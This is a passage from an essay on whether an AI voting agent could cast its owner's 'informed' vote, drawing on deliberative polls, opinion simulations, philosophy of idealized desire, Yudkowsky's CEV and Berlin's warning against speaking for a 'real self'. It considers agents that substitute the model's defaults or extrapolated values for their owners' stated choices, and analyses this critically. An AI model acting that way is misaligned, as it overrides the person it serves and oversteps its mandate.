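Most of the change in participants' views had faded ten months later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the 26 most polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by the following July. Across all five subjects, the lasting effect disappeared when the researchers compared participants with the control group.

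They aren't troubled by this when the aim is to consult the public. They want to know what people think when the arguments are fresh, and they expect opinions to drift back as memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news. This drift is more awkward for a voting agent. If the agent learned a Republican's views on refugees on Sunday afternoon in Dallas and was still voting on them in July, it might be casting informed votes that its owner no longer agreed with.

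Voting intentions for president, by contrast, still differed between participants and the control group in October 2020. Among participants, 59.5% intended to vote for Biden and 31.3% for Trump, a gap of 28.2 points. In the control group the gap was 3.8 points, close to the actual election result. The difference between the two groups is far larger than any in Bartels's simulations.

Some of the difference probably existed before anyone got to Dallas. The participants already included about three points more Democrats and five points fewer Republicans than the control group, and their policy views were somewhat more liberal. That eight-point head start might account for about a third of the difference. But the researchers also used the control group to predict how each participant would vote, based on party, opinions of the candidates and much else recorded in 2019. The predictions worked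 well for most people but underestimated support for Biden among those with middling policy scores, so the head start is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made participants more engaged in politics. By the following July, participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth hearing. They were also better at saying which party controlled the House and the Senate, although they had been no better at this right after the weekend, so they seem to have kept learning at home. If so, the facts they heard in Dallas may have affected their votes less than the interest in politics they gained there.

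### Facts without the weekend

A voting agent is more likely to give its owner a page of facts than to arrange for them to deliberate in person with other citizens. Fishkin and colleagues report that when researchers tested the parts of earlier deliberative polls separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

Survey experiments show that facts alone can change people's views, depending on which facts they hear and how they hear them. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (2000), James Kuklinski and colleagues gave some people several facts about welfare before asking for their views on it, which made no noticeable difference. In a second experiment, they asked people how much of the federal budget they thought went to welfare and how much should, then told some of them the true figure. It was much lower than most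 had guessed, and those who were told it became less keen on cutting welfare.

*Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) found that single facts, such as whether crime was rising or falling or how much of the budget went to foreign aid, significantly affected people's policy preferences. Part of the evidence came from randomized experiments, in which the informed and uninformed groups started out with similar education and curiosity. Gilens concluded that many Americans would hold different political views if they knew the relevant facts.

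Votes for candidates have proved harder to change. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled results from the Metaketa initiative's coordinated field trials, which gave voters information about politicians before real elections, and found little effect on how people voted. The researchers agreed on the analysis in advance, which made it hard to pick out favorable results afterward.

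These findings are fairly easy to reconcile because opinions differ in how much they depend on a single fact. A voter who learns that their mayor has spent money badly still has to weigh that against party, character and the alternatives, and may already have suspected it. A person who wants to cut foreign aid because they think it takes a fifth of the budget has an opinion that depends on one wrong number. Ana's support for the tariff is similar, since one fact about wages could change her vote, while ten facts about the history of tariffs might not.

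More recent research mostly finds that facts can change people's views. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites new experiments in which evidence changed people's policy attitudes, belief in conspiracy theories and even preferences between candidates. Older psychology research had suggested that people would argue such facts away. But changing a stated preference in an experiment may not change a vote months later, after a campaign.

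### Why the methods disagree

People who do well on political knowledge quizzes probably also differ from others in memory, curiosity and the company they keep, and demographic data won't capture all of these differences. Panish (2025) argues in *Informed or Overwhelmed?* that past research failed to separate information from cognitive ability. Among people with low cognitive ability, those who took in more political information had less stable and less consistent opinions, mainly on technical issues. A simulation that gives such a person a perfect knowledge score may therefore describe someone with the same job and income but different cognitive ability.

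The direction of the shifts has also made some people suspicious of the findings. Econlib quotes Robert Erikson, a political scientist unconvinced by Althaus's findings, on the informed public's preference for free markets and opposition to government services. Better-off people might be expected to hold the same economic views. Althaus controlled for income and education, but the controls may not have removed every effect of growing up comfortable.

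The philosopher David Estlund made a general version of this objection, arguing that some other trait correlated with education might bias the results by more than education improves them. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that his models use direct tests of knowledge rather than education, and that if someone names a missing factor, researchers can add it. Nobody can rule out every unknown bias, he says, but nobody can do that for ordinary elections either. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it's less reassuring about the size of the estimates, given how the referendum result changed when he added authoritarian attitudes.

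Quizzes may also test the wrong things. A person could name every member of the cabinet and still believe that foreign companies pay the whole cost of a tariff. Ahlstrom-Vij cites evidence that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, so a short quiz can indicate how much someone knows about politics more broadly. But Gilens found that measures of general knowledge don't adequately capture the effect of facts about a particular policy. If he's right, simulations may miss changes that would happen if people learned something directly relevant to the bill.

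In John Zaller's 1992 account of public opinion, people who follow politics closely are the best at recognizing which arguments come from their own party and rejecting the others. Raising Ana's quiz score might therefore make her more partisan instead of helping her understand tariffs.

Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Few people can study every issue, so it makes sense to rely on specialists who share your values, and well-informed people are better at choosing those specialists. He notes that Zaller himself rejected the idea that elites were leading people to opinions they would give up if they had the best available information. On this view, knowledge increases polarization because people with different values get better at finding the policies that fit them, and a model that removed their disagreements would no longer describe them.

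That is a reasonable defense of well-informed partisans, but it leaves Ana's agent with an odd standard, because her estimated informed preference would partly depend on what her party's leaders were saying that year. If they turned against tariffs, well-informed members would probably be the first to follow, and the estimate for Ana would change even though the tariff would affect wages in the same way.

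Modeling the referendum raises a similar problem. The leaders of both main British parties supported Remain in 2016. Better-informed people might have leaned toward Remain because they understood the European Union better or because they paid more attention to party leaders, and we can't tell from the model which explanation is right.

Deliberative polls avoid some of these difficulties, since the same people answer before and after. But they change much more than what people know. The moderators in Dallas encouraged people to treat each other as equals and to take opposing arguments seriously, and participants stayed in the same small group all weekend. A Republican who became more willing to accept refugees may have learned something about refugees, or may have come to like the Democrats in the group. Some participants may also have reconsidered what they cared about, which would again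 make the result closer to a reflective preference than an informed one.

Althaus had nearly the opposite complaint about these events, that a few days is too short. He thought being informed includes habits of thought and background knowledge that people build up over years, which affect how they interpret new information.

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, tried simulation and deliberative polling on the same sample of people and got broadly similar estimates. Knowledge had a strong effect on individuals' views. Much of that effect canceled out across the sample, but a significant minority of issues still showed large shifts in the total. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence that neither is badly wrong about the public as a whole. They could still disagree about which people would change their minds.

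### From a public to one person

In the invented example, Ana's chance of supporting the tariff fell from 69% to 55%. An agent has to vote yes or no. If it picks the more likely answer, it votes yes in both cases, so the information doesn't change its vote.

Suppose a thousand voters have exactly Ana's details. The model estimates that 690 of them support the tariff today and that 550 would if they were informed. If each voter's agent picked the more likely answer, all 1,000 would vote for the tariff, which is further from the informed total than today's 690. The agents could get the total about right by each voting no with a probability of 45%, but then chance would decide whose votes changed. That might be acceptable in a forecast, but it would be a strange way to represent Ana.

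The two percentages also don't show how many people would change their minds. At least 140 of the thousand would have to switch from yes to no. But as many as 760 could switch with the same totals, if all 310 current opponents came to support the tariff and 450 current supporters turned against it. Surveys that compare different people at different levels of knowledge can't narrow this range much. Deliberative polls can, at least for the people who take part, because they question the same people before and after they learn more.

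The models also leave out Ana's reasons. The formula gives her the same probability of supporting the tariff if informed as a colleague with identical details who supports it to protect domestic steel, although learning the truth about wages would change only Ana's vote. An agent that had talked to each of them for twenty minutes might predict their informed votes better than the best national survey could, if it was right about what the tariff would do.

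Research on "correct voting" comes closer to what an agent would need. A vote is correct in this sense if it matches the voter's informed preference. Researchers usually estimate that preference from what the voter says they care about and where the candidates stand. *The Role of Education in Political Information Processing and Correct Voting* (Goubin, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to study whether educated people are better at voting for what they want. An agent could take a similar approach to a bill, but it would also have to predict the bill's effects.

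Population estimates could still help designers decide where an agent should ask more questions. For example, Althaus estimated large shifts in opinion on taxes and spending, which suggests that an agent should be slow to assume its owner's quick answer on those subjects would stay the same with better information. The estimates could also help detect faulty agents. If a million agents meant to cast informed votes shifted support for a bill by thirty points, when simulations and deliberative polls on the same bill showed a shift of five, the most likely explanation might be that the agents had replaced their owners' views with the model's default.

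## What does "fully informed" mean, and does it give a single answer?

In the research on voters, people counted as informed if they scored well on a short quiz or spent a weekend reading briefing papers and talking with other citizens. Philosophers have used more demanding definitions. Most were trying to explain what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do, and many concluded that this depends on what the person would want if they knew enough. An agent that claims to cast Ana's informed vote needs a similar definition.

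Under most definitions, Ana would vote no once she knew the truth about wages. The definitions differ more when learning something would change what she cares about, and some may then give no single answer.

### Four accounts of an informed desire

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires. A person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant facts, as supported by the science of their day, reasons about them without mistakes, and sees which desires remain. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and the desires that survive it rational. Ana's agent would have to predict whether she would still want the tariff after repeatedly picturing smaller paychecks at the firms that buy imported parts. She probably wouldn't, but if her desire persisted after she lost her reason for it, it would pass the test and the agent would vote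 yes.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagined an adviser, A+, who is a person, A, given complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. What A+ wants for himself doesn't determine what is good for A, because the two may need different things. For example, A+ has no use for more information, but he may well want A to look for some.

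Ana's agent would have to predict how Ana-Plus would want Ana to vote. But Railton's account is about what is good *for Ana*, so an agent that adopted it unchanged might vote yes because the tariff protects her job. That would be following the best-interests standard. To get her informed preference instead, the builder must define Ana-Plus so that she leaves Ana's aims as they are, including her aim of voting for the town.

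David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine it as fully and accurately as possible. David Sobel points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that Lewis doesn't require knowledge of every fact. So Ana's agent would spend less time on trade statistics and more on working out how she would respond if she could accurately picture life in the town with and without the tariff.

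Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) makes the bolder claim that people have reasons to act only if all fully rational people would end up with the same desires. Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, reasons correctly, isn't depressed or apathetic, and tries to make their desires fit together. He was fairly optimistic that such people would end up with the same desires. If he was right, Ana's agent could work out what any fully rational person in her circumstances would want, and would hardly need to interview her about her values. It would vote the same way for anyone else in those circumstances.

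Smith accounts for differences in taste by treating them as part of a person's circumstances. Even a wine drinker can agree that someone who likes beer has a reason to order it. Sobel (1999) replies in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that many preferences don't work like tastes. Borrowing a distinction from Allan Gibbard, he calls some of them ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach is usually willing to eat it if they come to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. Smith needs everyone to agree on their ideals and on which preferences are ideals. A review in BEARS, an online review service at Brown University, adds that many different sets of desires may fit together equally well, so people could make their desires fit together and still want different things.

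In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now says that his earlier book's argument leads to a "dead end", and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency. He hasn't given up on objective morality. But a builder shouldn't assume that full information would make all voters agree. If it wouldn't, the agent needs to know a lot about Ana in particular.

### Why listen to an Ana who doesn't exist?

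David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?* challenges all accounts of this kind. If Ana's desires are what make something good for her, why should the desires of an imaginary, better-informed Ana count for more than her actual ones?

Enoch compares idealization to fixing a watch. The time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, so we charge the battery to make the watch more accurate. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and we would have no reason to fix it. Similarly, improving Ana's desires makes sense if they are evidence of an independent truth about what she should want. People who think her desires create that truth need another reason to improve them. Enoch argues that they can't just say idealized desires give more plausible answers, because that looks like adjusting the theory to get the answers we already wanted.

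Sobel thinks a better reason is that information lets people know what they are really choosing. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart may want the marriage she imagines, not knowing that they would make each other miserable. Sobel compares informing her to running a careful taste test, in which people rinse their mouths between ice creams so that they respond to the flavors themselves and not to other tastes, such as toothpaste. To do this, the organizers don't need a view about which flavor should win.

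Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Jurjako argues in *Normative Reasons* that at least some theories that base reasons on people's responses can justify idealization. One way he proposes is to revise what we ordinarily mean by reasons, and Enoch had already allowed that such a revisionary theory was in a stronger position.

Sobel's reply suits Ana's case well. She wants a tariff that would raise wages, and no such tariff is on the ballot. Sobel also credits a simpler defense to Donald Hubin. Ana already wants higher wages for the town, and the agent only corrects her belief about how to get them, so it doesn't need to consult an imaginary person. Enoch would ask why her deeper desire should override her wish for the tariff, since both are real. That is a fair question, though many voters in her position would probably say they cared more about the wages.

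This defense doesn't extend to reflective preferences. If a month of arguing with her neighbors would make Ana care about families in other towns, an agent that acts on that concern now isn't serving a desire she already has. Sobel's argument might cover part of the change, because a vivid sense of how higher prices affect those families is also accurate information. But a builder who counts vivid experience as information may be letting Ana's values change without having decided to.

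### Experiences that don't fit together

An adviser who knows everything would have to know what experiences are like as well as what happens. In a 1994 article, Sobel argued that nobody could know this about all the lives open to a person. One of his examples is a first kiss. Someone who had experienced a thousand possible first kisses could no longer experience one as a person who had never kissed anybody.

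Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online guide to the dispute, describes the two kinds of adviser Sobel considered. The first lives each possible life in turn and remembers them all, so the order affects how it experiences the later ones. The second forgets each life before starting the next, which keeps the experiences separate. But it may judge a life differently while living it than afterward, and someone has to decide which judgment counts.

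Connie Rosati published two related arguments in 1995. Norlin's (1995) review of her article illustrates the first with a woman who hurts her friends by pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how they feel, but if the woman has none, she may not care what this empathetic adviser wants for her. Rosati's second argument is that some choices determine what kind of person someone becomes. An adviser flexible enough to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of cheerful obtuseness might have no settled personality from which to prefer one.

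For a voting agent, the first argument seems more serious. Suppose Ana-Plus has learned exactly how it feels to lose a factory job, to run a struggling importer and to raise children on a budget that a tariff would strain. She has probably become more compassionate than Ana and much less attached to one town. Her vote might be admirable, but it is hard to say why it should count as Ana's vote.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Gerald Beaulieu answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among their motivations. If Ana already wishes she were more compassionate, a compassionate adviser has some claim to speak for her, but this reply doesn't help if she has no such wish. Norlin suggests lowering the standard, so that "full" information means everything the person is capable of knowing. Gwern describes others who think the critics demand too much precision. Stephen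 Campbell defends comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream. Anton Tupa doubts that an adviser has to adopt the viewpoint of a life in order to judge it.

These replies are more convincing for ballot measures than for whole lives. Ana only has to vote on one tariff, not rank every life she could lead. If all she cares about is the town's wages, she can do that without knowing what it is like to be anyone else.

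### The same facts in different words

Brandt's test requires people to picture the facts vividly. In 1988, David Velleman objected that the same facts can come in words, numbers, pictures or stories, and that these forms may affect a person's desires differently. If so, there may be no single set of desires that Ana would have after "vivid exposure to the facts".

Suppose a tariff costs each of 100 million households $9 a year and saves 1,000 jobs. An agent could tell Ana that it costs her household less than a dollar a month, or that it costs the country $900,000 for each job. Both statements are true, and each follows from the other with some arithmetic, but she might well vote yes after hearing the first and no after hearing the second. An agent could give her both, but it would still have to put one first.

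Don Loeb made related criticisms in 1995 and was also concerned that judgments keep shifting as more information comes in. Limiting the facts to the science of the person's day, as Brandt does, would stop the shifting, but Loeb thought this made a person's good depend too much on when they lived. That dependence is strange in a theory of the good, but a voting agent can't avoid it, because it must vote on what people know at the time of the election.

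Sobel's taste test helps here too, because it gives a builder a reason to reject any presentation that leaves Ana with a false picture, such as a moving story about a worker whose case is very unusual. But it doesn't help the builder choose between two accurate presentations, and the builder can't easily settle that choice by experiment. Railton concedes that giving people information, or even asking them to reflect, can change the desires we are trying to measure. He doesn't think this makes the desires unreal, but he wants people to be cautious in claiming to know them.

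### Two conversations and two votes

The order in which a citizen hears different concerns can be enough to decide her vote. Ana has now learned that the tariff would lower average pay in her town. To predict how she would vote after also reflecting on her values, her agent simulates two conversations. In one, retired workers tell her what the factory has meant to the town apart from wages. In the other, families elsewhere tell her how higher prices would affect them. Until now she has given no weight to either concern.

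With invented numbers, her support for the tariff is

$$S = -1 + 10f - 8s$$

where the $-1$ is the loss in local wages, $f$ is how much she cares about the factory's place in the town, and $s$ is how much she cares about families elsewhere. She votes yes if $S$ is above zero. Suppose the first conversation she has raises her concern for the people in it by 0.6. The second raises it by only 0.3, because by then she has a cause of her own and hears what they say partly as an objection to it.

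| What Ana does after learning about wages | $f$ | $s$ | $S$ | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has neither conversation | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | No |
| Talks to the workers, then the families | 0.6 | 0.3 | +2.6 | Yes |
| Talks to the families, then the workers | 0.3 | 0.6 | −2.8 | No |

Ana meets the same people and learns the same facts in either order, and neither order is obviously biased. If she had stopped after one conversation, the two results would have been even further apart, at +5.0 and −5.8.

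The agent could average the two orders, which gives −0.1 and a vote of no. But if the number for the families' costs were 7.5 instead of 8, the average would be slightly above zero and she would vote yes. Nobody could estimate such a number that precisely. A dozen conversations could also be ordered in nearly 480 million ways, and the builder would have to decide which orders to include in the average.

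The first row doesn't have this problem. Someone who reasons perfectly about probabilities reaches the same beliefs whatever order the evidence arrives in, and if their values also stay the same, so does their vote. So path dependence is mainly a difficulty for reflective preferences. It can still arise here if the agent predicts Ana's informed vote by simulating how she would read a briefing, because people give early and later evidence different amounts of attention.

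### How far should an agent extrapolate?

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the essay behind the shareholder proposal, is about what a superintelligent AI should do for all of humanity. It proposes that the AI do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they agree with one another.

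Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in another sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. Getting from the decision to the volition takes little inference here, but it would take much more to work out what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would want an AI's code to contain.

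Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far such a prediction can be trusted:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is, for instance because it depends on chance or on choices the person hasn't made yet.
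- Muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would reject a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't.

Correcting Ana about wages involves a shorter distance than the two conversations do. The conversations also create spread, because they lead to opposite votes. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by Krister Bykvist, discusses an example of muddle in which someone will wish they were single if they marry and married if they don't. A town could similarly wish it had no bypass if it builds one, and wish it had one if it doesn't.

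Yudkowsky wanted an instruction to do something to lose force much faster than a warning against it as distance and spread grow. A voting agent should apply this by letting a distant prediction prompt a warning to Ana, such as "you may regret this", without letting it decide her vote. Voting no whenever it is unsure would be a mistake, because a no vote can do as much harm as a yes. When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, or shuts down.

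He was much more cautious about people than about superintelligent machines. A friend shouldn't extrapolate your wishes past the point where you would readily agree, he wrote, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering in one another's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. A voting agent is more like the politician than the superintelligence, because it can't read Fred's brain and the company that made it may have interests of its own.

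Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, derives a similar limit from Railton's account. Railton's adviser can't reasonably want you to have a desire that would be irrational for you, and whether it would be irrational depends on how you could come to have it. So the adviser's wants for you are limited by what they could reliably explain to you. An agent that followed this rule would cast an informed vote only if it could give Ana reasons she could understand and check.

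Yudkowsky called his three measures ad hoc and warned that he might abandon the whole idea within a year. He kept it, but Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as a goal only for people who are extremely confident that they can make a very advanced AI pursue complicated aims. One criticism in the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* is that agreement becomes harder the further the extrapolation goes. An agent with one owner has a smaller version of this problem, because the longer it imagines Ana reflecting, the more chances her possible selves have to disagree.

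### Can preferences carry the weight?

All of these accounts begin with what a person wants and improve it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the wrong foundation for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with people's values. The usual approach, which they call "preferentist", assumes that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, that it is rational to do so, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of many users.

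Systems built this way often learn preferences from choices, using a formula known as Boltzmann rationality. For a yes or no vote it becomes

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(U_{\text{yes}}-U_{\text{no}})}}$$

where $U$ is how much the person values the expected result of each vote and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose the one they value more. A $\beta$ of zero describes Converse's coin-flippers, and a large one describes somebody who almost never makes a mistake.

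Suppose Ana has voted for 73% of the tariffs she has faced. The formula fits this record if she values having a tariff 1 point more than not having one and has a $\beta$ of 1. It fits equally well if she values having a tariff 1 point less and has a $\beta$ of −1, meaning she tends to vote against what she wants. Someone who wants higher wages but keeps voting for tariffs that lower them is doing this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out such alternatives. So an agent can't learn Ana's informed preference from her voting record without also knowing something about her reasons.

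Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often when they have to make a choice. Some values may also have no fixed exchange rate. Ana may care about both the factory and the families elsewhere, but there may be no fact about how many dollars of the families' money the factory is worth to her. In that case, the 10 and the 8 in the equation would be made up even if a perfect interviewer had supplied them, and the lack of a single answer would describe her accurately. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* similarly says that if some of your well-informed selves prefer one life and some prefer another, perhaps neither life is better for you.

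Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that the people affected would negotiate to suit its social role. A general assistant, for example, should act as a good assistant would. This is useful for voting agents, since we already expect lawyers to explain themselves and to ask when their instructions are unclear. The paper is a broad research agenda, however, and isn't meant to be decisive proof. Role standards can settle when Ana's agent should consult her and what it should disclose, but to decide how to vote on the tariff, the agent still needs some account of what she wants.

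### What a builder has to decide

Anyone who builds an agent to cast informed votes has to make at least six choices, whether directly or by leaving some to the language model.

| Choice | Some options for Ana's agent |
|---|---|
| Which facts count | Wages in her town only; prices elsewhere too; what life is like for the people affected |
| Whose evidence to use on disputed facts | An official forecast; an average of expert forecasts; sources she trusts |
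| Which traits stay fixed | Her job and party; her temperament; her attachment to the town |
| Whether her values may change | Never; only in ways she would welcome now; in any way reflection takes them |
| How much she reflects | Not at all; for an afternoon with a briefing; for a month of conversations |
| What to do when routes disagree | Average them; ask her; abstain; return to an earlier point |

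The simplest rule is to include only the facts that bear on the reasons Ana has given. This keeps the task manageable, but it can't reveal a concern she never thought to mention. An agent might therefore briefly describe a bill's other large effects and ask whether any matter to her.

Disputed facts can change how an agent votes for Ana even when her values are clear. In Ana's story, the tariff's effect on wages was known, but a real agent would have only forecasts. Suppose one forecast gives a 60% chance that average pay in the town will fall by $300 a year and a 40% chance that it will rise by $600. The expected change is a rise of $60, so an agent that goes by expected pay votes yes. If a second forecast puts the chances at 70% and 30%, the expected change is a fall of $30, and the agent votes no. Both forecasts make a fall more likely, and they differ by only ten percentage points, a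 small disagreement by the standards of economics.

Deciding which traits to hold fixed can matter just as much. In the model of Britain's referendum, the estimated effect of knowledge halved when voters' authoritarian attitudes were held fixed. An agent has to make this choice for each owner, with less data.

Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals offers one way to decide whether values may change. The agent could ask Ana how she would want it to vote if she someday stopped caring about the town. If she says it should follow her new feelings, her attachment is more like a taste. If she says she would be making a mistake and it should still vote for the town, the attachment is an ideal, and the agent has a good reason to hold it fixed. People may find such questions hard to answer, but nobody is better placed than Ana to say how she views her own values.

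More reflection may correct a hasty judgment, but each further step also gives the agent another chance to predict her wrongly and makes the result harder for her to recognize. Yudkowsky's rule for friends, to stop where the person would no longer readily agree, seems a sensible limit for an agent that votes without asking. It would allow the correction about wages and rule out most of what might follow from a month of imagined conversations.

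If different routes still give different votes and there is time, the agent should ask Ana. If there isn't time, it could return to the last point where the routes agreed, which for Ana is the no vote she would cast after learning about wages. The agent would need a rule for how much disagreement is too much, because a builder who runs enough simulations will nearly always find one in which she votes the other way.

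## Is it paternalistic to cast the vote a person would cast if informed?

Suppose Ana supports a tariff because she doesn't know what it would do to wages in her town. Her agent correctly works out that she would oppose it if she knew, so it votes no. She could reasonably complain that the agent has treated her like a child.

The fullest answer to this complaint comes from Ahlstrom-Vij, the philosopher who estimated how informed voters would have decided Britain's referendum. He argues that people who vote on a false belief aren't voting for what they really want, and that correcting their votes isn't paternalism in the usual sense because votes mainly affect other people. If he is right on both points, Ana's complaint is much weaker than she thinks.

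### An election that counts informed votes

Ahlstrom-Vij calls his proposal modelled democracy. Every adult would still take part, but would vote through a long face-to-face interview like the ones academics use to study elections. People would say what they want, give details such as age and income, and answer questions about politics. A statistical model would then estimate how each person would have voted if they had answered all the political questions correctly, and the average of these estimates would decide the election. If experts disagreed about which details the model should hold fixed, officials could average the results of several reasonable models.

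In the earlier invented example, Ana would have a 55% chance of supporting the tariff if she had a perfect score. Modelled democracy would count her as 0.55 of a vote for the tariff and 0.45 against. It would do the same if she had actually answered every question correctly and voted yes, because 55% is the estimate for well-informed people like her. A designer could fix this by counting the actual votes of people with perfect scores, but few people would have one.

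Ahlstrom-Vij calls the proposal "radical, controversial, and incomplete" and compares his paper to a pilot study. He wants to deal with voters' ignorance without taking away anyone's right to vote. Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, is more willing to take that right away. He defends epistocracy, a term for systems that give more political power to people who know more, for example by requiring voters to pass an exam. But in a 2016 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, he also described a "simulated oracle" that works much like modelled democracy. He calls a version of it enlightened preference voting in a later chapter, *In defense of epistocracy* (2022).

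Any such system needs a test, and a party in power could write one that favors its own supporters. Brennan suggests using an existing test, such as the American citizenship exam, or letting the public choose one democratically. He argues that voters may be able to say what a good voter should know even if they don't know it themselves.

### Did Ana really want the tariff?

Some economists infer people's preferences from their choices, so they would say that Ana prefers the tariff if she votes for it. Ahlstrom-Vij objects with an example. A voter is choosing between two economic policies that are identical except that one sharply reduces immigration. The voter picks that one to help the economy, not knowing that immigration tends to help it. If the voter learned this and someone asked, "Was that really what you wanted?", the answer would probably be no. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that the voter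 chose the policy without ever preferring it.

He quotes the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who made a similar point in 1995. Goodin wrote that when people choose in ignorance, we can serve their real preferences only by "censoring the misleading indication" that their choices give.

An obvious reply is that the voter did prefer the policy and then changed their mind. Ahlstrom-Vij answers with what he calls the argument from regret. If the voter had only changed their mind, he says, they would think their own past vote was a pity, just as they would a stranger's vote for the same bad policy. But their own vote troubles them more, and he thinks this makes sense only if they acted against what they actually preferred at the time, and so let themselves down.

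A simpler explanation is that people feel worse about what they did themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something no bystander feels, and this has nothing to do with his preferences. Ana might feel worse about her own vote just because she cast it.

People also regret votes after their values change. A man who voted for the death penalty at 25 may be ashamed of it at 50 because he now thinks executions are wrong. If regret revealed what people had really preferred all along, he would have opposed the death penalty even as he voted for it, which is hard to believe. Tulenheimo and Ronzitti (2024), in *Democracy and Knowledge*, divide a decision into what people want and their assessment of how to get it and what the consequences would be. They point out that the assessment can change what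 people want. So a preference that appears after someone learns more may be a new one.

Ahlstrom-Vij is still right that Ana's vote works against an aim she had before she knew anything about the tariff's effects, which was higher wages for her town. But she also wanted the tariff, and we don't need to decide that only one of these wishes was real. In *Respect for what?*, Grill proposes that respecting someone's will means respecting both their choices and their preferences, giving some priority to informed and coherent preferences. On this view, Ana's agent has a reason to vote yes and a reason to vote no. It can usually avoid choosing between them by telling her how the tariff would affect wages.

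The argument from regret is also a stronger argument for an agent that knows Ana's reasons than for modelled democracy. The colleague who shares all of Ana's recorded details wants the tariff to protect domestic steel, so he would have nothing to regret if he learned the truth about wages. The model would still count nearly half of his vote against the tariff.

### Speaking for someone's "real" self

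In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) described how the idea of a real self can excuse oppression. The idea starts with the harmless wish to be one's own master. People then speak of a higher, rational self that should control a lower one full of passions and mistakes. Someone who claims to know what a person's higher self wants can then ignore everything that person says and tell them they are freer as a result.

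Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them. But he objected to treating what a person would choose if they were different as what they actually choose, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". Anyone who does this no longer has to justify overriding people's choices, because on their view they are following those choices.

Ahlstrom-Vij comes close to doing what Berlin warned against. He equates people's real preferences with their informed ones, and concludes that a government chosen by his model would still rule according to the people's preferences. Berlin's warning doesn't show that such a government would be bad. But it would be more honest to say that modelled democracy overrides many people's votes to serve their aims better, and then to argue that this is worth doing.

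Berlin's main targets appealed to a hidden will that contradicted everything a person said and felt, and some of them identified it with the will of a church or a state. Correcting Ana's belief about wages is much milder, because she has said openly that she wants higher wages. The danger grows as the idealization becomes more demanding. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* identifies the same problem in theories that define well-being as getting what you want. The more conditions a desire has to meet before it counts, the greater the worry that policies based on the theory will override people's actual desires. An agent that votes according to what Ana would value after a month of imagined conversations is much closer to what Berlin feared than one that corrects her about wages.

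Ronald Dworkin made a related point about consent in the 1970s, when he criticized John Rawls for using an imaginary contract to support principles of justice. Suppose a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would sell it for $100 if anyone offered. Nobody makes an offer, and on Tuesday he learns what it is worth. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle a buyer to the painting for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract, even a weak one.

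The owner of the painting would have agreed out of ignorance, while Ana would vote no because she knew about the wages, so her hypothetical vote is a much better guide to what she should do. Because it still isn't an instruction, though, it gives her agent an excellent reason to tell her about the wages but not permission to vote no.

### Votes that affect other people

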